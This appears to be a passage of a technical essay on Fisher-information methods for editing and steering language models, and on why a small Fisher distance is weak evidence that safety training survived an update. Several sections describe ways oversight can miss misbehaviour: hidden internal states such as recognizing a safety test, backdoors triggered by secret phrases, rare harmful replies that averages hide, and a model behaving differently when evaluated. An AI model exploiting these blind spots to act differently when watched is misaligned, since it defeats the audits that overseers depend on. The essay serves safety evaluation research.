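The curvature edit suppressed unseen quotations far better than BalancedSubnet did. But SVD did about as well as the curvature edit, so this experiment does not show that curvature is necessary for reducing recitation. The evidence for curvature is stronger on a 1-billion-parameter model, which recited 28% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 40% after SVD.

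The results were similar for an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. Each edit reduced the share of these labels that the classifier reproduced from 82% to 3.5%. It gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images after the curvature edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit.

The researchers used a list of memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, although computing the curvature does not require one. Some memorized text was still recoverable after the edit. When they varied the position of the prompts, the average exact recitation grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The researchers expect memorized text to resurface after further training and do not claim to have removed it completely.

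The edit had very different effects on other abilities. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Science questions, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Trivia questions, with a source article | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Trivia questions, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
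| Counting objects in a list | 62.4 | 39.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |

The model could still reason from information in the prompt, but it became much worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. The gain on Boolean expressions is only 12 questions out of 250 and could be chance. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit had little effect on recall of common relations such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model.

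### Why low curvature does not mean unimportant

Removing components with low average curvature cost the model a third of its accuracy on school mathematics. One likely reason is that little ordinary text requires exact calculation, so the directions used for arithmetic have low curvature when averaged over that text. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether those directions store memorized sums or a precise general procedure, and they warn that low-curvature directions could contain sophisticated structure.

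Like a weight's Fisher entry, the ranking also ignores each component's size, |Cᵢⱼ|. In K-FAC's quadratic approximation, removing a component causes a KL divergence of ½Cᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ, so the edit can remove a large component that affects outputs more than a small one it keeps. Ranking by the whole expression would better predict the damage to ordinary outputs, but still only as an average over inputs.

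Dilution can also hide components that cause dangerous behaviour only on rare prompts, so an auditor cannot skip a component just because it has low curvature on ordinary text. Removing low-curvature components might remove the dangerous behaviour, but it could also remove refusals that only rare prompts trigger. Merullo and colleagues did not test for either effect.

### The pullback metric

The Fisher metric for activations starts at the final layer. Let r be the activation there. Each token t in the vocabulary has its own output vector wₜ, and its logit is wₜᵀr, plus a constant in some models. The score with respect to r is wₜ − w̄, where w̄ is the average output vector weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. The Fisher is therefore the covariance of the output vectors,

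F_output = Σₜ pₜ (wₜ − w̄)(wₜ − w̄)ᵀ.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* proves this formula and notes that the rank of the matrix is at most the number of activation dimensions or one less than the vocabulary size, whichever is smaller.

With only two tokens, the rank of F_output is at most one. Suppose "yes" has the output vector (1, 1) and "no" has (−1, 1). If r = (a, b), the logits are a + b and −a + b, and the probabilities depend only on their difference, 2a. At a = 0, each token has a probability of 50% and F_output = diag(1, 0). Changing a by 0.1 causes a divergence of about 0.005 nats. Changing b by 1,000 is a Euclidean step 10,000 times longer, but it causes no divergence and has a Fisher length of zero because it raises both logits equally.

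When the vocabulary is large, there may be no direction in which the Fisher information is exactly zero, but it can be close to zero in many directions. Sensitivity to a also falls as the model becomes more confident, even though a still controls the answer in the same way.

For an earlier layer, let h be the activation and J the matrix of derivatives of r with respect to h. A small change δ in h moves r by about Jδ, so

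KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀF_output(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀF_output J.

The matrix G is the pullback metric. It differs for every prompt, and in this form it measures only the effect on the next token. Like Fisher lengths for weights, lengths under G do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

### FishBack and the least disruptive steering step

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely without changing the weights. Most methods add a fixed vector and treat steps of equal Euclidean length as equally disruptive. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the pullback metric to look for a step that changes a chosen concept while disturbing the rest of the output as little as possible.

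They represent the concept by a direction β in the final layer, which they estimate from pairs of words such as "run" and "runs". At the earlier layer, the concept score rises fastest along q = Jᵀβ. The steering problem is to minimize ½δᵀGδ while raising the score by a fixed amount ρ, so that qᵀδ = ρ. The solution is

δ* = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q),

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which ignores directions that G makes exactly flat. This is a natural gradient step with a fixed gain instead of a fixed KL budget.

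In the earlier two-parameter example, with G = diag(100, 1) and q = (1, 1), the best step that achieves a gain of 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, compared with 0.126 nats for a step along q with the same gain.

The optimality proof covers small steps and the total change in the output. A second theorem extends it to off-target change, which is change in the probabilities of words outside the concept pairs. This theorem requires the ratio between the two forms' probabilities to be the same in every pair. For example, if "walks" is twice as likely as "walk", then "runs" must be twice as likely as "run". Real models satisfy this only approximately.

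The step that Wang and colleagues tested also differs from the formula. They added damping, then fixed the cosine between the step and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for two larger models, because the solved direction can make very slow progress on the concept. But in the larger models, the solved direction's cosine with q already had a median of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the layer, so fixing it at 0.5 usually turned the step further from q. In the two-parameter example, the same adjustment gives a divergence of 0.076 nats, which is less than moving along q gives but 15 times the minimum.

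The experiments tested three concepts, all changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They steered each model until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability shared by the two forms, then compared the methods' off-target divergence at the same level. The table shows the median ratio of each method's divergence to FishBack's, so a ratio above 1 means FishBack had less off-target divergence. The last row uses the best of the five existing methods in each case.

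| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with a flat metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method per case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The flat-metric row is the best evidence that the geometry itself helps, because the flat version uses the same q and the same procedure as FishBack. However, the Qwen comparison covers only the selected cases where both versions reached the target. The flat version reached only 23% to 36% of the Qwen targets, while FishBack reached 68% to 75%.

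For the two larger models, the table covers early and middle layers. About three-quarters of the way through those models, only 3 of 36 comparisons remained significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a more even metric at those layers, which leaves less for the correction to improve.

The task also suited the method, because the concept was about to appear in the next token. The researchers used only positions where the model's three most likely next tokens were all on a list of verb forms and had a combined probability of at least 70%. They did not test honesty or refusal, which are usually expressed over many tokens.

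### Predicting the cost of an intervention

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Dario Picozzi tested whether the metric can predict the advantage of such a step before anyone takes it. For a direction u, the predicted divergence per squared unit of gain is proportional to

Π(u) = uᵀGu / (qᵀu)².

The predicted advantage of the damped natural gradient over a step along q is Π(q) / Π((G + αI)⁻¹q), where α is the damping. Without damping, this ratio is about 25.5 in the two-parameter example.

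Picozzi compared predicted and measured ratios in 3,515 interventions on 11 models, using three objectives and three depths. The median measured ratio was 97% of the prediction, which used no fitted parameters. Averaged over models, the measured advantage fell from 92% of the prediction for the smallest interventions to 76% for the largest.

Picozzi also compared ten models by calculating, for each one, the Fisher distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of 200 sentence openings. The rankings of pairs by distance were largely similar across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88. The same comparison using middle-layer activations gave 0.62.

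This agreement is little evidence that the models work the same way internally. Models that predict the same language accurately must produce similar distributions, and the distances depend only on those distributions. Picozzi proves a version of this convergence. He separately compared the directions to which outputs are most sensitive, and only about 9% of the overlap between model families remained after he accounted for the overlap that similar token probabilities would produce.

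### From sensitivity to meaning

The direction that changes the next token most need not carry the concept behind the answer. Suppose a model is about to give medical advice, and "The" and "A" each have a 50% chance of being its first word. The most sensitive direction at that position may only swap one article for the other. The first word may not depend on whether the advice will be correct.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* links geometry to meaning by definition. It models a layer's activations as a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer, and defines a direction along that surface as an infinitesimal change in meaning. In models whose layers have 768 to 2,048 dimensions, it estimates that the surface has at most about 20 dimensions at any layer. These estimates use Euclidean distances between activations, so they do not test whether the Fisher metric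 measures meaning.

Picozzi offers some evidence that distances between a model's outputs partly reflect differences in meaning. He averaged the distance rankings of several models and compared the result with distances from a separate model that encodes the meaning of sentences. On prompts whose next token answered a factual question, the correlation was 0.44, falling to 0.23 after he controlled for similar spelling. A classifier trained on one model's output distances, when applied to other models, also identified which of eight topics a prompt belonged to 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These results concern whole prompts, and in the factual case the next token is the answer itself, so they do not show that any single sensitive direction represents a concept.

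Steering does not identify such a direction either. FishBack starts from a concept that the researcher has already defined with word pairs, and uses the metric only to determine how to move. The solution avoids sensitive directions where possible. In the example, nearly all the movement is along the less sensitive parameter. In GPT-2 Small, the solved direction had a median cosine with q of only 0.13 at layer 3 and 0.45 at layer 11. A successful steering vector may therefore differ greatly from the direction along which the concept score rises fastest.

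The Fisher estimate closely predicted the effect of removing features from Pythia-410M. It outperformed the feature's activation strength, which had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the measured divergence. But Picozzi notes that the estimate measures a feature's effect on the output, not what the feature represents. To test a proposed meaning, a researcher could check whether the feature responds to the concept in many wordings, and whether changing the feature alters the behaviours that the concept should affect.

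### Effects on later tokens

In a transformer, later positions can use the activations from earlier ones, so changing an activation at the end of a prompt can affect the hundredth token of the reply without affecting the first. Suppose a direction in activation space encodes whether the model will leave a security hole in the tenth function of a program. The first token may be "import" either way, and then the pullback metric for the next token gives that direction a length of zero.

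A metric for the whole reply would add up the effects at every position,

G_reply = E[ Σₜ JₜᵀFₜJₜ ],

where Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation at position t with respect to the activation being changed, Fₜ is the output Fisher there, and the average is over replies sampled from the model. This takes much more computation, because the derivatives must pass through the whole reply. Researchers would also need to report the sum or the largest term, because an average per token can hide a large change at one position.

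Picozzi partially tested how well the next-token metric predicts later effects. He used four prompts to find an activation change that made four models more truthful or less sycophantic, and limited side effects with a metric averaged over the ends of four reference prompts. The divergence over whole continuations of the reference prompts was about three to six times lower than with a plain gradient step of equal effect. The change also worked on average on eight new prompts per objective. The next-token metric can therefore reduce disturbance later in a text. But the continuations were fixed and belonged to the same four prompts that defined the metric, so the test could miss side effects on other prompts or in replies that differ from those continuations.

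### Internal states that leave the output unchanged

A model can also represent something that has no effect on any output the researcher measures. In the two-token example, b could record whether the model has recognized a prompt as a safety test. If the answer is the same either way, the metric gives b no weight. The same information could strongly affect the output on another prompt, such as one that offers an opportunity to misbehave. Averaging the metric over more prompts helps only if the model uses the information on some of them.

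Even on the same prompt, a larger change in a direction with zero length can affect the output. Suppose b is in an earlier layer, and a later layer adds max(0, b − 5) to the logit for "no". At b = 3, small changes have no effect, so the metric is zero in that direction. Raising b to 15 adds 10 to the logit, which increases the probability of "no" from 50% to more than 99.99%.

A probe, which is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, can detect the information in b whether or not the output depends on it. However, the probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. An auditor looking for a hidden belief or plan could start with a probe, then change the activation on prompts where the belief or plan should matter and measure the effect on complete replies.

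This check matters more when steering with the pullback metric. The method keeps next-token divergence low by moving mainly along directions that barely affect the next token, and those directions may hold information the model will use later. Damping limits how far the step moves along them, but it does not separate directions the model never uses from directions that affect only later tokens, because the metric is small for both.

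## From a small Fisher distance to a claim about safety

Researchers who protect safety training or limit policy updates often infer that a model's safe behaviour is intact if the update is short under a Fisher matrix computed on safety data. Springer and colleagues derive this inference explicitly. They measure a safety skill by the average log-probability that the model assigns to reference answers, and assume that the original model's answers follow the same distribution as the references. The loss of skill after a small update δ is then the mean KL divergence between the old and new models on safety prompts, which is about ½δᵀFδ.

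A small KL divergence limits the change in every behaviour that a judge could recognize from a reply, because sorting replies into categories, such as refusals and answers, can never increase the divergence, however the categories are defined. Suppose the mean divergence on harmful requests is 0.0005 nats per reply. If the old model refused 99% of these requests, the new one refuses at least 98.6%. If the old model never gave a dangerous answer, the new one does so at most 5 times in 10,000.

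In practice the matrix is approximate, the sensitive directions can move during fine-tuning, and small updates can add up to a large one. But even with an exact matrix and a single update, the argument needs five premises:

1. The sampled prompts represent those the model will meet in use.
2. A small average change rules out any important change.
3. The update is small enough for the quadratic formula.
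4. Directions with zero Fisher information have no effect.
5. The likelihood of reference answers represents the safety property.

### Prompts missing from the sample

If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. If it contains none, a weight that matters only for that behaviour gets an estimated Fisher entry of zero, and an update can change the weight by any amount without adding to the Fisher distance. A sample of 100, the number that Springer and colleagues used, would miss the behaviour 99% of the time. A sample needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the behaviour.

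Such behaviours matter because of the scale of deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs on one query in 10,000 would occur about 100,000 times in every billion queries.

A defender can reply that small samples still contain information about rare failures. Jones and colleagues estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, then fit a curve to the ten highest values and extrapolate. In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks as a power of the number of prompts. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase.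 The worst in 10,000 should have 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 should have 10⁻¹.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main test of forecasts for the worst prompt, 34% were too low.

Another reply is to search for rare failures in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling takes too much compute. It writes the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. If a tenth of inputs reach the first threshold, and a tenth of those reaching each threshold also reach the next, one input in a million reaches the sixth. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe behaviour under an explicit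 distribution of prompts. Its estimates agree closely with direct sampling where both are feasible, but it does not validate them for much rarer behaviour.

These methods help most when rare failures are extreme cases of common weaknesses. A backdoor triggered by one secret phrase may not affect replies to other prompts, so extrapolating from those prompts would miss it. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues also assume that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. All three methods measure behaviour directly, so they can strengthen a safety case with evidence that the Fisher distance does not provide.

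### Averages that hide harm

Even if the researcher samples the rare prompt, a change of 5 nats on one prompt in 10,000 adds only 0.0005 nats to the mean, the same as a change of 0.0005 nats on every prompt. The 5-nat change can sharply reduce refusals on the affected prompt, as in the TRPO example, while the 0.0005-nat change barely affects refusals on any prompt.

Averaging over the possible replies to each prompt hides rare replies in the same way. The probability of a dangerous reply can rise 100-fold, from one in a million to one in 10,000, with a divergence of only 0.0001 nats.

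Current models do give harmful replies at these low probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

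Mistakes by the automated judge could account for some of this increase. If each request were sampled 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

A small mean KL divergence limits how common large changes are. A fall in the refusal rate on a prompt from 99% to 50% requires a divergence of at least 0.64 nats, so if the mean is 0.0005 nats, at most about one prompt in 1,270 can change that much. That may be good enough if each failure is a rude reply, but not if a single failure could help someone build a weapon.

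A researcher can also report the distribution of δᵀFδ across prompts instead of its mean. For a fixed update, computing the value for each prompt takes no more work than computing the average, and the largest values identify the prompts to examine. This keeps averaging from obscuring large changes on individual sampled prompts, but it can still miss large changes in rare replies to them.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare harmful replies with importance sampling. They make harmful replies more common through activation steering, sample from this altered model, and weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.5 under the altered one. Out of 500 samples, about 250 are then harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002, so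 the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. In contrast, 500 replies sampled from the original model would usually include no harmful ones. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The same method showed that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A Fisher matrix computed on one wording of each request may therefore describe other wordings poorly.

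### Steps outside the quadratic range

As with EWC, the quadratic formula predicts a divergence of 0.10 nats, instead of the actual 0.64, for an update that lowers the chance of refusing a harmful request from 99% to 50%. It predicts the same divergence for an equal step in the opposite direction, which would raise the chance of refusal to 99.99% and has an actual divergence of 0.04 nats. A Fisher distance therefore cannot distinguish an update that halves the chance of refusal from one that raises it.

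The best defence is that researchers can keep updates small. The formula is accurate for small enough updates, and Batra and colleagues found that it closely predicted the damage from fine-tuning at the sizes they tried. But how small an update must be depends on the model and the direction of the update, so researchers must check this for each application.

A simple way to check the quadratic formula is to apply half of the update. If the formula holds, the full update causes four times the divergence of the half. In the example, half the change in the logit lowers refusals to 91% and causes a divergence of 0.063 nats. The full update causes about ten times as much, so the formula is inaccurate for an update of this size.

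If the update already exists, the researcher can run the original and updated models on the safety prompts and measure the KL divergence directly. This is much better than relying on the quadratic estimate, and often easier. The Fisher is still useful for choosing which update to make.

### Directions with zero Fisher information

A direction with zero Fisher length may have no effect on the model's outputs, as when the outputs depend on two weights only through their sum and one weight increases by as much as the other decreases. But zero Fisher length only guarantees that the quadratic term of the KL divergence is zero, and higher-order terms may be nonzero.

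Suppose a model's logit for "yes" is the product of two weights, a and b, which both start at zero, so the probability of "yes" is 50%. Changing either weight alone has no effect, so every entry of the Fisher matrix at this starting point is zero, and the divergence estimated from it is zero for any change in the weights. But raising both weights to t makes the logit t² and causes a divergence of about t⁴/8 for small t. At t = 0.1, the divergence is 0.00001 nats. At t = 2, it is 1.3 nats, and the probability of "yes" is 98%.

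LoRA has a similar structure. It adds a product BA to a weight matrix, and B usually starts at zero, so every Fisher entry for A starts at zero too. A researcher who computes the Fisher for LoRA's own weights at that point would conclude that changes to A have no effect, although they do once B is no longer zero. Springer and colleagues avoid this problem by using the change in the full weight matrix.

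Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models like these. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses Watanabe's definitions, under which a model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere, meaning that every nonzero step has a positive Fisher length. Otherwise the model is singular. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular.

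Using the Hessian instead does not solve the problem. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) notes that at parameters where the network reproduces the true distribution, if the Fisher matrix is degenerate, the Hessian of the KL divergence is too.

Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, shows how the Fisher can still reveal the missing terms. Suppose the KL divergence grows as t²ᵏ with distance t from a point where the model fits the data exactly. An ordinary direction has k = 1, and the example with two weights has k = 2. Shirodkar proves that the squared Fisher length of a unit step, measured at distance t, is proportional to t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. A researcher could measure this squared length at several distances, plot it against distance on log-log axes, and calculate k from the slope, which is 2(k − 1). In the example the slope is 2. Measured slopes matched the predictions in three controlled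 families of models. The method is harder to apply to a language model because the theory assumes an exact fit to the data.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the whole neighbourhood of a minimum instead of one direction. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the simplest case, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ for small ε, and the exponent λ is the LLC. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two parameters each:

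| Loss | LLC | Volume when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | falls 10,000-fold |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | falls 10-fold |

Both second derivatives of the second loss are zero at the origin, so its quadratic approximation there is completely flat. The LLC still distinguishes it from a constant loss.

Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) by sampling weights near the trained ones with noisy gradient steps. The estimate is the average rise in loss from the trained weights to these samples, multiplied by n / log n, where n is the number of training examples. The estimates closely matched the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true value for an ordinary image classifier, so there they only compared estimates between similar models.

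The LLC does not show whether a particular update is safe. It is one number for a neighbourhood, so it cannot identify which direction removes refusals, and it depends on the data used to define the loss. A low LLC on ordinary text means that many nearby models predict that text about equally well, but some of them may refuse far fewer harmful requests.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a broader case for the theory. It argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, so alignment requires understanding what structures the data produce inside a model. It also points out that the theory sometimes predicts a preference for a simpler, less accurate model over a complex, accurate one. This is a reason to study how models learn safe behaviour, but it does not make a small Fisher distance stronger evidence of safety.

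Higher-order effects are tiny for short steps, but Fisher penalties and trust regions allow training to take long steps in directions where the Fisher matrix is zero. Damping would limit those steps. Comparing the full update with half of it can help detect higher-order effects. In a direction with k = 2, the full update causes about 16 times the divergence of the half update, compared with about four times when the Fisher term dominates.

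### Reference answers as a stand-in for safety

The derivation by Springer and colleagues assumes that the original model matches the reference answers exactly. If it doesn't, the loss of likelihood has a linear term, which the Fisher distance omits. Suppose every reference answer is a refusal, but the model refuses only 99% of the time. Lowering its logit for refusal by 0.1 reduces the log-probability of refusal by about 0.001, while the quadratic formula gives 0.00005. Springer and colleagues say that their main results extend to weaker conditions, but the simple equation between lost skill and KL divergence holds only when the match is exact.

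A large Fisher distance can also be a false alarm, because likelihood depends on wording. If a model changes from beginning 99% of its refusals with "I can't" to beginning 99% of them with "I won't", the divergence is 4.5 nats but safety is unaffected. The divergence was only 0.0001 nats when the dangerous reply became 100 times more likely.

Jones and colleagues faced a similar choice when they measured misuse. They could compute the probability of one specific harmful answer in a single forward pass, but that probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions worded differently. Sampling replies and checking them for useful information comes closer to the real concern but takes much more computation.

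A defender can avoid reference answers by measuring the KL divergence over complete replies from the original model. The limits on refusals and dangerous answers then hold however a reply is judged. This answers the objection about wording well, but a model that stays close to the original would also keep its faults. Staying close to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, would preserve the rare harmful replies that Angell and colleagues found.

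### Direct tests for four kinds of claim

Different safety claims need different tests. The table gives the most important failure for each kind of claim and an experiment that could expose it.

| Claim | Failure that matters most | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| This data caused the behaviour | The score describes a slight change in weighting, while other data may teach the same behaviour | Retrain several times without the data, and compare with removing equally many random examples |
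| Safety training survives | The sampled prompts miss those on which refusals have changed | Compare many replies before and after the update, on new harmful requests in varied wordings |
| The knowledge is gone | The model stops producing the knowledge but keeps it in its weights | Train briefly on related material, and compare the speed of recovery with a model that never learned it |
| Training stayed close to the reference | A small average hides large changes on rare prompts or in rare replies | Measure the KL divergence over whole replies for each prompt, and estimate the rate of harmful replies separately |

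Kowal and colleagues ran a version of the first test in both directions. They removed the examples with the highest influence on misaligned behaviour, and in the other direction they removed those with the lowest, which should make the behaviour worse.

### What developers rely on

A limited search of system cards and risk reports from 2026 found no developer claim that relies on a Fisher distance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about sabotage on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and an assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, also draws on monitoring of training environments and training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a training-data review.

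For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with three interpretability methods: sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features; attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another; and activation oracles, models that answer questions about activations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as another model, Sol. OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use after release.

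Behavioural evidence also has a coverage problem. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed that report and mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because the model might recognize that it was being tested. The assessment had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour. A Fisher matrix computed on the same test prompts would not fix the coverage problem, because it would only measure how the weights affect the model's behaviour during tests.
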